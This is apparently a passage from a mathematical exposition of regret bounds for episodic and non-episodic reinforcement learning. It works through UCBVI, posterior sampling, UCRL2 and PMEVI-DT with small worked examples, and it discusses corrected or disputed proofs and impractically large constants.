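$$V_{k,h} - V_h^{\pi_k} \;\le\; b + (\hat{P} - P)V_{k,h+1} + P\left( V_{k,h+1} - V_{h+1}^{\pi_k} \right).$$

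The last term is the same difference one step later, averaged over the true next state. Applying the inequality again and again until the end of the episode gives

$$V_{k,1}(s_1) - V_1^{\pi_k}(s_1) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}^{\pi_k}\left[ \sum_{h=1}^{H} \Big( b(s_h,a_h) + (\hat{P} - P)V_{k,h+1}(s_h,a_h) \Big) \right],$$

where the expectation is over episodes that the agent really plays. This unrolling turns the error about a long plan into a sum of one-step errors at the states the agent visits. A poor estimate for a pair that the agent's policy never reaches adds nothing.

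In the workshop example, suppose an episode has three steps and starts with a worn machine, which the agent runs until it breaks. The agent estimates the probability of a breakdown as 0.4 instead of 0.5 and, for simplicity, adds no bonus. It then computes a value of 2.0 for a policy whose true value is 1.8. At the first step, the error moves 0.1 of probability from a broken machine (computed value 0.1) to a worn one (1.6), which adds 0.15. At the second step, the same error adds 0.1 if the machine is still worn, which has a true probability of 0.5, so it contributes 0.05. The error has no effect at the third step because the episode ends there. The total is 0.2, which equals the difference between the computed and true values.

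Hoeffding's inequality does not apply to the remaining term, $(\hat{P} - P)V_{k,h+1}$, because $V_{k,h+1}$ depends on the same data as $\hat{P}$. Azar and colleagues split this term into $(\hat{P} - P)V_{h+1}^{*}$, which is no larger than the bonus, and a correction, $(\hat{P} - P)(V_{k,h+1} - V_{h+1}^{*})$. They show that the correction is at most $1/H$ times the difference at the next step, plus a term of order $SH^2/n$. The first part multiplies the total by $1 + 1/H$ at each step, and so by at most $e \approx 2.7$ over an episode. The $SH^2/n$ term matters early on but shrinks quickly as $n$ grows.

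### Adding up the bonuses

What remains is the potential argument from the bandit, with $SA$ pairs in the role of the arms and $HK$ steps in the role of the pulls. Each visit to a pair adds about $H/\sqrt{n}$, so the same summation gives regret of order

$$H\sqrt{SA \cdot HK} = \sqrt{SAH^3K}.$$

The terms of order $SH^2/n$ add up to about $S^2AH^2$, because $1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/n$ grows only logarithmically. In the full theorem, regret is at most $20H^{3/2}L\sqrt{SAK} + 250H^2S^2AL^2$ with probability at least $1-\delta$, where $L$ is a slightly larger logarithm.

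### Smaller bonuses from the variance

The bonus above allows for an error proportional to $H$ at every step, even though the steps cannot each decide the whole outcome of the episode. If the first step decides whether the agent earns everything or nothing, no uncertainty remains at the later steps.

The law of total variance expresses this exactly. For a policy $\pi$, a given starting state and rewards that are not random,

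$$\text{Var}\left( \sum_{h=1}^{H} r_h \right) = \mathbb{E}\left[ \sum_{h=1}^{H} \sigma_h^2 \right], \qquad \sigma_h^2 = \text{Var}\left( V_{h+1}^{\pi}(s_{h+1}) \mid s_h, a_h \right).$$

At each step the agent observes the next state, which changes its expected total reward. These changes have mean zero given everything that happened before, so they are uncorrelated and their variances add.

The total reward lies between 0 and $H$, so its variance is at most $H^2/4$. With $H = 20$, a single step can have a standard deviation of 10, and the standard deviations of 20 such steps would add up to 200. But the expected variances add up to at most 100 over the episode, so the expected standard deviations add up to at most $\sqrt{20 \times 100}$, or about 45. This is smaller than 200 by a factor of $\sqrt{20}$, and in general the factor is $\sqrt{H}$.

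To make use of this, Azar and colleagues replace Hoeffding's inequality with Bernstein's, in which the error of an average is about $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$ plus a term of order $H/n$. The main part of the new bonus is therefore $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, up to a logarithmic factor. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

$$\sum_{k,h} \frac{\sigma_{k,h}}{\sqrt{n_{k,h}}} \;\le\; \sqrt{\sum_{k,h} \sigma_{k,h}^2}\; \sqrt{\sum_{k,h} \frac{1}{n_{k,h}}}.$$

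The first sum is of order $KH^2$ and the second of order $SA$ times a logarithm, so regret is of order $H\sqrt{SAK}$ instead of $\sqrt{SAH^3K}$.

The agent does not know the variance of the optimal values, so it uses the variance of its own computed values, which can be too small. At the beginning, for example, every computed value is $H$, so the variance is zero. Azar and colleagues cover the difference by adding a third term to the bonus, which shrinks as the agent visits the possible next states. Their final bound is $30HL\sqrt{SAK} + 2500H^2S^2AL^2 + 4H^{3/2}\sqrt{KL}$.

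### The lower bound

In many tasks the transition probabilities also depend on the step. The agent must then learn about $SAH$ combinations of state, action and step instead of $SA$ state-action pairs. Replacing $S$ by $SH$ in $H\sqrt{SAK}$ gives $\sqrt{SAH^3K}$. This is the same rate as that of the Hoeffding version with fixed transitions, but it applies to a harder class of environments.

Domingues, Ménard and colleagues (2020) prove in *Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs* that no algorithm can improve on this rate. In their hard environments, the agent begins in a waiting state, which it can leave at any point in roughly the first third of the episode. It then moves down a tree, choosing a branch with each action, and takes one more action at the leaf it reaches. That action leads to a good state or a bad one with equal probability, except that a single combination of step,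 leaf and action raises the probability of the good state by $\varepsilon$. The agent then stays in that state until the episode ends. The good state gives a reward of 1 on each of the later steps, and the bad state gives nothing.

The number of combinations is of order $HSA$, so the agent faces a bandit with that many arms, one pull per episode and rewards of order $H$. The bandit lower bound $\sqrt{AT}$ then becomes $H\sqrt{HSA \cdot K}$, which is $\sqrt{SAH^3K}$. The complete proof uses the KL divergence and Pinsker's inequality, as for the bandit, and shows that once $K$ is at least $HSA$, every algorithm has expected regret of at least about $\sqrt{SAH^3K}/118$ in one of these environments. If the transitions are the same at every step, the lower bound is of order $\sqrt{SAH^2K}$, which the Bernstein version of UCBVI matches for large $K$, apart from logarithmic factors.

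### How many episodes it takes

UCBVI reaches the optimal rate only when the first term of its bound is larger than the others. When transitions differ by step, the second term is of order $S^2AH^3$, and it dominates until $K$ reaches about $S^3AH^3$. Researchers call this threshold the burn-in cost. It arises because the agent's model has $S^2$ transition probabilities for each action, while the lower bound grows as if there were only $S$ quantities to learn for each action.

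Zhang and colleagues removed the burn-in cost in 2023. They analysed a modified version of an optimistic algorithm called MVP (Monotonic Value Propagation) and proved a regret of order $\min\{\sqrt{SAH^3K}, HK\}$ for every $K$, up to logarithmic factors. The difficulty was again that the computed values depend on the same data as the estimated probabilities, which they handled with a new way of separating the two. The table below lists the burn-in costs from their comparison with earlier algorithms. The last column evaluates the formulas for $S = 20$, $A = 5$ and $H = 20$, without constants and logarithms.

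| Algorithm | Burn-in cost | Episodes |
|---|---|---|
| UCBVI (2017) | $S^3AH^3$ | 320 million |
| EULER (2019) | $S^2AH^3(\sqrt{S}+\sqrt{H})$ | 143 million |
| UCB-Advantage (2020) | $S^6A^4H^{27}$ | $5 \times 10^{45}$ |
| MVP (2021) | $S^3AH$ | 800,000 |
| UCBMQ (2021) | $SAH^5$ | 320 million |
| Q-EarlySettled-Advantage (2021) | $SAH^9$ | $5 \times 10^{13}$ |
| Modified MVP (2023) | None | 1 |

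UCB-Advantage and Q-EarlySettled-Advantage are model-free, meaning they store estimated values without estimating the transition probabilities. They need less memory, but their guarantees take far longer to become optimal.

Even without a burn-in period, the optimal rate is slow. In the same environment, $\sqrt{SAH^3K}$ is $\sqrt{800{,}000\,K}$. An agent can lose at most 20 per episode, so this rate is below the maximum possible regret of $20K$ only when $K$ exceeds 2,000 episodes.

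| Episodes | Total regret | Regret per episode | Share of maximum reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 40,000 | 20 | 100% |
| 200,000 | 400,000 | 2 | 10% |
| 20 million | 4 million | 0.2 | 1% |

The rate is vacuous up to 2,000 episodes, because an agent that never earned any reward would satisfy it. The average loss it allows falls to 1% of the maximum reward only after 20 million episodes, or 400 million steps, which is a lot for an environment with only 100 state–action pairs. If the transitions are the same at every step, both thresholds are 20 times lower, at 100 and one million episodes.

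The theorems themselves are much weaker than these figures because of their constants. Drago, Mussi and Metelli (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of UCBVI*, reworked the proofs to make the constants as small as they could. They also found that the original bounds lacked a factor of $e$ and that the stated burn-in condition for the Hoeffding version was too low by a factor of $H$. Their bound for the Bernstein version is

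$$24eL\sqrt{HSAT} + 616eH^2S^2AL^2 + 4e\sqrt{H^2TL}.$$

For 20 states, 5 actions, 20 steps per episode and $\delta = 0.01$, this bound exceeds the largest possible regret until the agent has completed about 130 billion episodes. Nearly all of the bound comes from its second term.

Algorithms do better in practice than such bounds suggest, but Drago and colleagues found that constants matter there too, because they set the size of the bonuses. Their first experiment used randomly generated MDPs with 3 states, 3 actions and episodes of 5 or 10 steps. MVP and the Hoeffding version of UCBVI began to show sublinear regret only in the runs of one million episodes, while both Bernstein versions did far better throughout. The second experiment used RiverSwim, a standard test of exploration in which a swimmer must keep swimming against the current to reach the best reward. With 5 states and episodes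 of 10 steps, the smaller bonuses cut UCBVI's regret by a factor of 1.87. MVP did not reach sublinear regret during the experiment, even though they had simplified it to suit the setting. MVP therefore had the worst results despite having the best theoretical guarantee, although the experiments were small, with 10 runs in the first and 4 in the second.

### Posterior sampling

An agent can also explore without a bonus, using posterior sampling for reinforcement learning (PSRL). *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling* (Osband, Russo and Van Roy, 2013) studies an agent that starts with a prior distribution over environments. Before each episode, the agent updates this distribution with its data, draws one environment from the posterior and follows the best policy for that environment until the episode ends. As the data accumulate, the posterior narrows and the draws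 vary less. *Towards instance-dependent regret optimality in Episodic MDPs with Posterior Sampling* (Boone, Kone and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which the agent needs only counts, since it can draw each state-action pair's transition probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over lists of probabilities.

The proof assumes that nature draws the true environment $M^{*}$ from the agent's prior. Given the data before episode $k$, the true environment and the sampled environment $M_k$ then have the same distribution, because both follow the posterior. Their optimal values therefore have the same expectation. Write $V^{\pi}(M)$ for the value of policy $\pi$ in environment $M$, and note that $\pi_k$ is optimal for $M_k$. Then

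$$\mathbb{E}\left[ V^{*}(M^{*}) - V^{\pi_k}(M^{*}) \right] = \mathbb{E}\left[ V^{\pi_k}(M_k) - V^{\pi_k}(M^{*}) \right].$$

The right-hand side no longer contains the unknown optimal policy. It is now the difference between one policy's values in two environments, which expands into one-step errors as before. Both environments probably lie within the same confidence region, so the errors shrink with the number of visits and the potential argument applies. In the UCBVI proof, optimism ensures that the computed value is at least the optimal value in every episode. Here the two values only need to be equal on average, and the agent needs no bonus.

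A small example illustrates the identity. Suppose a worn machine is either fragile, and breaks with probability 0.5 when run, or sturdy, and never breaks. The prior gives each case probability 0.5. Each episode has three steps and starts with a worn machine. The best policy earns 2 if the machine is fragile, by repairing it first, and 3 if it is sturdy, by running it at every step.

| True machine | Sampled machine | Value in sampled environment | Value in true environment | Regret |
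|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fragile | Fragile | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Fragile | Sturdy | 3 | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| Sturdy | Fragile | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Sturdy | Sturdy | 3 | 3 | 0 |

In the first episode the four cases are equally likely, and the average regret is $(0.2 + 1)/4 = 0.3$. The average difference between the two value columns is $(3 - 1.8)/4$, which is also 0.3. The two quantities are equal on average over the prior, but not row by row.

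Boone and colleagues report that the Bayesian regret in the original analysis is of order $\sqrt{H^3S^2AK}$. This exceeds the optimal rate by a factor of $\sqrt{S}$, which Osband and Van Roy later removed.

### When the prior is wrong

If the true environment is not drawn from the agent's prior, the true and sampled environments no longer have the same distribution and the identity fails. A weaker bound still holds if no environment is more than $c$ times as likely in reality as under the prior. Expected regret is never negative in any environment, so the overall expected regret is at most $c$ times the Bayesian bound. Kosoy's factor of $N$ for $N$ candidates that are equally likely under the prior is the special case in which one candidate is certain to be the true environment.

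If the prior excludes the true environment, $c$ is infinite and no guarantee remains. Suppose the agent's prior includes only 0.1 and 0.2 as probabilities that a worn machine breaks, but the true probability is 0.5. Running the machine is the best first action under both hypotheses, so the agent does it in every episode, however many breakdowns it sees. It loses 0.2 per episode, so its regret grows linearly.

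Even if the prior spreads its weight over all possible transition probabilities, the argument does not give a worst-case bound, because each single environment has probability zero. Boone and colleagues report that no worst-case bound is known for plain PSRL, although it has done well in experiments against algorithms that use bonuses. A paper that appeared a month earlier, *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), claims in its title the optimal rate for posterior sampling. The two statements need not conflict, since an algorithm can reach that rate in Bayesian regret without a worst-case guarantee.

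Boone and colleagues analyze a variant of PSRL in which the agent samples an environment and checks whether the best policy for it is also optimal under the estimated probabilities. If so, the agent follows the policy that is best under those estimates. Otherwise, it explores with a fixed randomized policy. They prove that, starting from a uniform prior, the agent's expected regret in any single environment with a unique optimal policy eventually grows only in proportion to $\ln K$, as in the Lai–Robbins bound. The constant depends on the environment and can be very large, so the result doesn't bound the worst-case regret over all environments.

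### A worst-case bound and its correction

Agrawal and Jia (2017), in *Optimistic posterior sampling for reinforcement learning*, obtained a worst-case bound by adding optimism back to posterior sampling. For each state–action pair, their agent draws a number of samples roughly proportional to $S$ from a widened posterior, so that at least one is probably optimistic enough. It then plans as if it could choose the most favourable sample for each pair. Their theorem covers a single run without resets, where the diameter $D$, the longest expected travel time between two states, replaces the episode length. They first gave a rate of $D\sqrt{SAT}$ for large $T$, a factor of $\sqrt{S}$ better than the $DS\sqrt{AT}$ of Jaksch and colleagues.

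The improvement did not hold up. It relied on a lemma that limited

$$\max_{v \in [0,D]^S} (\hat{p} - p) \cdot v$$

to about $D\sqrt{2\ln(1/\rho)/n}$ with probability $1-\rho$, where $\hat{p}$ is the estimate of a distribution $p$ over $S$ states after $n$ observations. That is the right limit for a fixed $v$, but the maximum picks $v$ after seeing the data. Zhang and Ji (2019), in *Regret Minimization for Reinforcement Learning by Evaluating the Optimal Bias Function*, gave a counterexample with equally likely states. With 1,000 states and 1,000 observations, for instance, about 37% of the states do not appear in the data. If $v$ is $D$ on the states that appear and 0 on the rest, the error is about $0.37D$, while the lemma allows less than $0.1D$ for $\rho = 0.01$. *Concentration Inequalities for Multinoulli Random Variables* (2020) examines the same lemma and notes that the total error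 in the estimated probabilities grows with $\sqrt{S}$.

Agrawal and Jia revised the result in the journal version, *Optimistic Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which gives a rate of $DS\sqrt{AT}$, the same order as that of Jaksch and colleagues. The mistake concerned the difference between a fixed value function and one that depends on the data, which Azar and colleagues had treated carefully.

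### Where the proof uses the reset

The UCBVI proof relies on the reset throughout. The induction starts at the end of the episode, where every policy has a value of zero, and the unrolling stops there after $H$ steps. No value can exceed $H$, which determines the size of the bonuses. Most importantly, regret compares the agent's policy with the optimal policy from the same starting state in every episode, so ending one episode in the worst possible state does not put the agent at a disadvantage in the next.

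One bad episode therefore adds at most $H$ to the regret. Suppose nobody can repair a broken machine in the workshop, but a working one is in place at the start of each episode. After a breakdown, the agent loses only the reward it could have earned in the rest of that episode. The bound still holds, and the agent can learn the probability of a breakdown by breaking machines over many episodes. The upper bounds also apply to the hard environments of Domingues and colleagues, which contain a bad state that the agent cannot leave before the reset.

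The same error can lose far more reward without resets. In the earlier example, 20 million episodes of 20 steps make 400 million steps. If the agent wrecks the machine in the first episode, it loses at most 20 units of reward with a reset and almost 400 million without one. An episodic bound therefore applies only if the reset undoes everything that matters, which is true in a simulator but not for a robot that starts its next attempt damaged.

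The proof does not require the agent to be able to reach every state, or to return to a state within an episode. A state-action pair the agent rarely visits adds few terms to the sum of bonuses, and a state it cannot reach adds none. In a single run without resets, the agent and the benchmark may soon be in different parts of the environment and never be in the same state again. Agrawal and Jia give this as a reason the analysis of UCBVI is hard to extend to such runs. A bound for such a run also has to count the reward the agent loses while returning to a good state, and it requires an assumption that the agent can return.

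## Regret bounds for one unbroken run

In a run without resets, regret over $T$ steps is $T\rho^{*}$ minus the total reward received, where $\rho^{*}$ is the best long-run average reward. The bounds depend on the time the agent needs to get back to a good state instead of the episode length.

### Diameter and bias span

In a simple example, an agent moves along a corridor of ten rooms with a slippery floor. In each room it can go left, go right, wait or ring a bell. An attempt to enter the next room succeeds with probability 0.45, and otherwise the agent slips and stays where it is. The agent earns a reward of 1 for each step in room 10 and nothing in the other rooms.

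The corridor is a communicating MDP, which means that from every state some policy leads to every other state. The diameter is the expected length of the longest such journey when the agent travels as fast as possible:

$$D = \max_{s \neq s'} \min_{\pi} \mathbb{E}^{\pi}\left[ \text{steps from } s \text{ to } s' \right].$$

Moving by one room takes $1/0.45$, or about 2.2, steps on average. The longest journey covers nine rooms, so $D = 20$.

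The bias span also takes rewards into account. The bias $h^{*}(s)$ measures how much total reward the agent gains or loses in the long run by starting in state $s$. It satisfies

$$h^{*}(s) + \rho^{*} = \max_a \Big( r(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, h^{*}(s') \Big),$$

and the span is its largest value minus its smallest. In the corridor, the best policy walks to room 10 and waits there, so $\rho^{*} = 1$. An agent that starts in room 1 misses 20 steps of reward on the way, and the span is 20. If every step in the other rooms earned 0.9, the same walk would cost only 0.1 a step. The span would then be 2, while the diameter would still be 20.

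Bartlett and Tewari (2009) prove in *REGAL* that the span never exceeds the diameter when rewards lie between 0 and 1. An agent in a bad state can always travel to a better one, and it loses at most $\rho^{*}$ per step on the way. In the workshop example, the longest journey is from a broken machine to a worn one, which takes ten steps of repair and ten of running, so the diameter is also 20. The span is only 9.1 because the agent earns full reward during the ten steps of running.

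Bartlett and Tewari work with a larger class, the weakly communicating MDPs, which may also contain transient states that the agent eventually leaves for good under any policy. Suppose the corridor has a porch where every action leads into room 1. If no policy leads back to the porch, the diameter is infinite. The span rises only from 20 to 21, because an agent starting in the porch needs one extra step.

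### The UCRL2 algorithm

Jaksch and colleagues extended optimism to communicating MDPs with an algorithm called UCRL2. It divides the run into phases of varying length and keeps one policy throughout each phase. A new phase starts from the current state, without a reset. At the beginning of a phase, at time $t$, the agent does the following:

1. It estimates the mean reward $\hat{r}(s,a)$ and the transition probabilities $\hat{P}(\cdot \mid s,a)$ from its $n(s,a)$ visits to each state–action pair. It then treats as plausible every MDP whose rewards $\tilde{r}$ and transitions $\tilde{P}$ satisfy

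$$|\tilde{r} - \hat{r}| \le \sqrt{\frac{7 \ln(2SAt/\delta)}{2n}}, \qquad \sum_{s'} |\tilde{P}(s') - \hat{P}(s')| \le \sqrt{\frac{14 S \ln(2At/\delta)}{n}}.$$

2. It finds a nearly optimal policy for the most favourable plausible MDP, using extended value iteration.
3. It follows this policy until the visits to some pair during the phase equal all earlier visits to that pair. The count has then doubled, and a new phase begins.

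Extended value iteration is dynamic programming in which the agent chooses the environment as well as the action. It starts with $u_0(s) = 0$ and repeatedly computes

$$u_{i+1}(s) = \max_a \Big( \tilde{r}(s,a) + \max_{\tilde{P}} \sum_{s'} \tilde{P}(s')\, u_i(s') \Big),$$

with the highest plausible reward in place of $\tilde{r}$. The inner maximum looks difficult, since there are infinitely many plausible distributions, but a simple procedure solves it. The agent adds as much probability as the limit allows to the state with the highest value and takes it from the states with the lowest. Suppose that in room 3 the estimates for going right are 0.45 for room 4 and 0.55 for staying, and that the limit on the total difference is 0.2. The agent then plans as if it had a 10% chance of landing directly in room 10 and only a 45% chance of staying in room 3.

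The values $u_i$ keep growing because each iteration adds one more step of reward. The agent therefore stops iterating when every state's value rises by the same amount, to within $1/\sqrt{t}$. That common increase is the average reward $\tilde{\rho}$ the agent expects in the optimistic MDP.

### How the diameter enters the proof

If the true MDP is among the plausible ones, $\tilde{\rho}$ is at least $\rho^{*}$, apart from the small error in value iteration. The regret on each step is then at most about $\tilde{\rho} - r(s,a)$. Once the iteration has converged, $\tilde{\rho}$ is approximately $\tilde{r}(s,a) + \tilde{P}u(s,a) - u(s)$, so

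$$\tilde{\rho} - r \;\approx\; (\tilde{r} - r) + (\tilde{P} - P)u + (Pu - u).$$

The reward error $\tilde{r} - r$ shrinks as in the bandit. The difference $Pu - u$ is the expected change in value from one step to the next. Over a phase, these changes add up to the difference between the values of the last and first states, plus random noise that contributes order $D\sqrt{T}$ over the whole run. The remaining term, the transition error $(\tilde{P} - P)u$, determines the final bound.

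The proof limits it by showing that the optimistic values of any two states differ by at most $D$. Suppose an agent in room 1 can walk to room 10 in 20 steps and follow the best plan from there. It misses at most 20 units of reward on the way, so the value of room 1 is at most 20 below that of room 10. The argument works in the optimistic MDP because the true MDP is plausible, so the agent may choose the true transition probabilities there and complete any journey in at most $D$ steps.

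The values can therefore be shifted to lie between $-D/2$ and $D/2$ without changing the transition error. Both $\tilde{P}$ and $P$ lie within the confidence limit $d$ of the estimate, so their total difference is at most $2d$ and the transition error is at most $D \times d$. With a limit of 0.01 and a diameter of 20, the agent may lose up to 0.2 a step. With a diameter of 100, the same limit allows a loss of 1 a step, which is no restriction.

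The limit $d$ is of order $\sqrt{S/n}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. The sum of $1/\sqrt{n}$ over the run is of order $\sqrt{SAT}$, by the potential argument used for the bandit. Multiplying this sum by $D\sqrt{S}$ gives $DS\sqrt{AT}$.

The doubling rule matters because it limits how often the agent changes policy, and each change can add up to $D$ to the regret. An agent that changed its destination at every step might never reach one. The rule allows at most $SA \log_2(8T/SA)$ phases. For the corridor's 40 pairs and five billion steps, that is about 1,200 phases, whose policy changes add at most 24,000 to the regret in total.

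### The upper bound and the lower bound

In the journal version of their paper, Jaksch and colleagues prove that with probability at least $1 - \delta$, for every starting state and every $T > 1$,

$$\text{Regret}(T) \le 34\, DS \sqrt{AT \ln(T/\delta)}.$$

In the corridor, $S = 10$, $A = 4$ and $D = 20$. At 95% confidence, this bound exceeds $T$, the largest possible regret, until about 4.7 billion steps. It falls to 1% of $T$ only after about 64 trillion steps.

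They also prove that every algorithm has regret of at least order $\sqrt{DSAT}$ in some communicating MDP. Their hard environment consists of about $S/2$ copies of a two-state MDP, in which one state gives a reward of 1 per step and the other gives 0. The agent leaves the rewarding state with probability $q = 4/D$, whatever action it takes. It returns from the other state with probability $q$, except that in one copy a single action raises this to $q + \varepsilon$. Further actions let the agent move between the copies, which are connected in a tree. If $D = 80$, then $q = 0.05$ and the ordinary actions give an average reward of 0.5. An action with a return probability of 0.06 would raise the average to 0.545.

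Finding this action is a bandit problem with on the order of $SA$ arms. Distinguishing a probability of $q$ from $q + \varepsilon$ takes about $q/\varepsilon^2$ trials, so testing all the arms takes about $SAq/\varepsilon^2$. If $\varepsilon$ is near $\sqrt{SAq/T}$, the agent cannot finish testing within $T$ steps. Until it finds the better action, it loses about $\varepsilon/q$ in reward per step, ignoring constants. Its total loss over the run is about $\sqrt{SAT/q}$, which is of order $\sqrt{DSAT}$.

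The lower bound, including its constant, is $0.015\sqrt{DSAT}$. It holds when there are at least 10 states and 10 actions, the diameter is at least $20 \log_A S$, and the run lasts at least $DSA$ steps. For 10 states, 10 actions, a diameter of 20 and a trillion steps, it gives a regret of about 670,000, while the upper bound is about 119 billion. The rates differ by a factor of $\sqrt{DS}$, which is only about 14 here. The rest of the gap comes from the constants and the logarithm.

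### What the constant predicts in practice

A constant that holds for every MDP can be far too large for a particular one. Part of the 34 comes from combining smaller terms into a single formula. The transition errors alone contribute a constant of about 9, with a slightly larger logarithm. Even that term exceeds $T$ in the corridor until about 320 million steps. The proof also allows an estimation error to move probability between the best state and the worst, whose values can differ by 20. In the corridor, an action moves the agent at most one room, and the values of neighboring rooms differ by only 2.2.

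Some of this waste affects the algorithm as well as the proof. After a million steps in the corridor, the confidence limit on a state-action pair's transitions rules out nothing unless the agent has visited that pair at least about 660 times. An algorithm with tighter limits could learn much faster.

Tossou, Basu and Dimitrakakis (2019), in *Near-optimal Optimistic Reinforcement Learning using Empirical Bernstein Inequalities*, tested such an algorithm, UCRL-V, which bases its limits on the observed variance. They claim regret of order $\sqrt{DSAT}$ for UCRL-V, which would match the lower bound. One of their test environments is a chain of 20 states with a diameter of 475, in which going left always succeeds and going right succeeds once in 25 attempts. The left end gives a reward of 0.8 a step and the right end 0.9, so the agent has to give up a good reward for a long time to find a slightly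 better one.

Over the 16.8 million steps of the experiment, no agent could have a regret of more than about 15 million. At the confidence level used, the regret bound is about 8.3 billion for UCRL2 and about 22 billion for UCRL-V, even though UCRL-V's bound has the better rate. Both bounds are vacuous, and they rank UCRL2 ahead of UCRL-V, although UCRL-V learned the task within the experiment and UCRL2 did not finish learning it. An algorithm based on posterior sampling settled early on the region that looked best and never recovered, although it had beaten UCRL-V on the easier RiverSwim task.

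Tossou and colleagues also varied $D$ and $S$ in a similar chain, where going left returns the agent to the start, and averaged the regret over 50 runs. UCRL-V's regret grew roughly as $\sqrt{DS}$, while the other algorithms' regret grew faster. In this family of environments, the theoretical rate was a much better guide than the constant. But the test cannot confirm a worst-case theorem, because it covers only one kind of environment.

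### From diameter to bias span

The diameter can be large because of differences in travel time that hardly affect reward. In the corridor where the other rooms pay 0.9, the bound for UCRL2 uses $D = 20$ even though starting in the worst room costs only 2. Bartlett and Tewari therefore proposed choosing an optimistic MDP $M$ by maximizing

$$\rho^{*}(M) - C \times \text{span}(M),$$

where $C$ determines how strongly the agent avoids environments with a large span. Their algorithm, REGAL, would have regret of order $S\sqrt{AT}$ times the span. But the right value of $C$ depends on how often the agent will visit each pair during the coming phase, so it cannot run the algorithm in this form. A second version, REGAL.C, considers only MDPs whose span is below a known limit $H$, and its regret is of order $HS\sqrt{AT}$. The designer has to supply $H$.

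Later papers dispute the proofs of two other results in the same paper. REGAL.D is a version that needs no limit on the span, but its regret bound is larger by a factor of $\sqrt{S}$. Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric (2018), in *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes*, report a major flaw in its proof. Bartlett and Tewari also sketched a proof that regret must be at least of order $D_{\text{ow}}\sqrt{SAT}$, where $D_{\text{ow}}$ is the longest expected time needed to reach the best state. Osband and Van Roy (2016), in *On Lower Bounds for Regret in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this sketch counts the same loss more than once. A bad decision can add $D_{\text{ow}}$ to the regret because up to $D_{\text{ow}}$ idle steps follow it, but the agent cannot make the same bad decision again during those steps. In the workshop, an agent cannot break a machine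 that is already under repair. Osband and Van Roy conjectured that some algorithm attains regret of order $\sqrt{DSAT}$.

Boone and Zhang (2024), in *Achieving Tractable Minimax Optimal Regret in Average Reward MDPs*, prove that their algorithm, PMEVI-DT, has regret of order $\sqrt{\text{span} \times SAT}$ for large $T$, up to logarithmic factors. This matches the lower bound for MDPs with a given span. Since the span is at most $D_{\text{ow}}$, the result also contradicts the lower bound that Bartlett and Tewari sketched. PMEVI-DT needs no prior knowledge of the span, and its computing time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

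PMEVI-DT keeps the phases of UCRL2 and changes the value iteration. The agent uses its data to estimate how much the bias can differ between states. After each iteration, it adjusts the computed values so that their differences stay within these estimates. It also uses a variance-based error for the plausible bias functions to limit how much a favourable choice of transition probabilities can raise a value.

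The table compares the rates, following Boone and Zhang. The last column gives their values for the corridor with rewards of 0.9 and 1, where the diameter is 20 and the span is 2. These values omit constants and logarithms. Where an algorithm requires the span, the value is for a designer who knows it exactly.

| Algorithm | Regret rate | Needs a limit on the span | Practical to compute | Multiple of $\sqrt{T}$ |
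|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCRL2 | $DS\sqrt{AT}$ | No | Yes | 400 |
| REGAL.C | $\text{span} \times S\sqrt{AT}$ | Yes | No | 40 |
| Zhang and Ji's algorithm | $\sqrt{\text{span} \times SAT}$ | Yes | No | 8.9 |
| PMEVI-DT | $\sqrt{\text{span} \times SAT}$ | No | Yes | 8.9 |

The bound for PMEVI-DT grows at the optimal rate only after an extremely long run. The bound has a second term of order $\text{span} \times S^{5/2}A^{3/2}T^{9/20}$, and because the exponent $9/20$ is so close to $1/2$, this term dominates until $T$ reaches about $\text{span}^{10} S^{40} A^{20}$. In the original corridor, with a span of 20, that is around $10^{65}$ steps. The theorem shows which growth rate is possible, but an agent in the corridor would never run long enough for that rate to describe its guarantee.

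Boone and Zhang's account of the earlier literature also casts doubt on UCRL-V. They write that only Zhang and Ji's algorithm had reached the optimal rate before theirs. If the theorem for UCRL-V were correct, UCRL-V, a practical algorithm, would have achieved $\sqrt{DSAT}$ five years before theirs. This disagreement does not identify an error in the proof, but it is a reason not to treat the theorem as established. The experimental results for UCRL-V do not depend on the theorem.

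### States the agent cannot reach

Even when the agent never encounters a dangerous state, UCRL2 can fail if the list of states includes one that the agent cannot reach. UCRL2 assumes that this state gives the highest reward and that every action has a small chance of leading there. Jaksch and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm then fails to find an optimal policy. In the corridor with a porch, an agent that starts in room 1 would keep looking for a way into the porch.

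Fruit and colleagues point out that such states are common. In the video game Breakout, a wall of bricks with a hole in the middle is a valid picture, but the player cannot produce it from a full wall. In Mountain Car, a standard control task, the usual list of positions and speeds includes combinations that the car cannot reach.

A limit on the span solves this problem because it rules out MDPs in which a state is both very valuable and very hard to reach. Some Bayesian regret bounds for posterior sampling also assume a limit on the span of every MDP that the prior can produce. Fruit and colleagues use a simple example to show that such a limit probably does not exist for most continuous priors, including the standard Dirichlet prior.

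Their own algorithm, TUCRL, needs no limit on the span. If the agent has tried a state-action pair more than about $\sqrt{t/(SA)}$ times without reaching an unvisited state, it assumes for now that the pair cannot lead there. With 40 pairs and a million steps, the threshold is about 160 attempts. The threshold rises with time, so the agent later reconsiders. TUCRL's regret is of order $\sqrt{T}$ and depends on the diameter of only the reachable part, provided the agent starts there and can always return to its starting state.

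### Logarithmic regret

As in the bandit, regret in one fixed environment can grow much more slowly than $\sqrt{T}$. Jaksch and colleagues prove that the expected regret of UCRL2 is at most

$$34^2\, \frac{D^2S^2A \ln T}{g}$$

plus a constant that depends on the environment. Here $g$ is the difference in average reward between the best policy and the next best. In the workshop, $g$ is 0.36 and the leading term is about 23 million times $\ln T$. For a million steps that is over 300 million, so the logarithmic rate is no help at this scale.

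*Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes* (Boone, 2025) gives an algorithm whose expected regret in any communicating MDP $M$ is $K(M)\ln T$ plus terms that grow more slowly than $\ln T$. The constant $K(M)$ is the best possible, since it matches a lower bound that Boone and Maillard published the same year. Earlier algorithms with a proven optimal constant mostly required an ergodic MDP, in which every policy keeps visiting every state.

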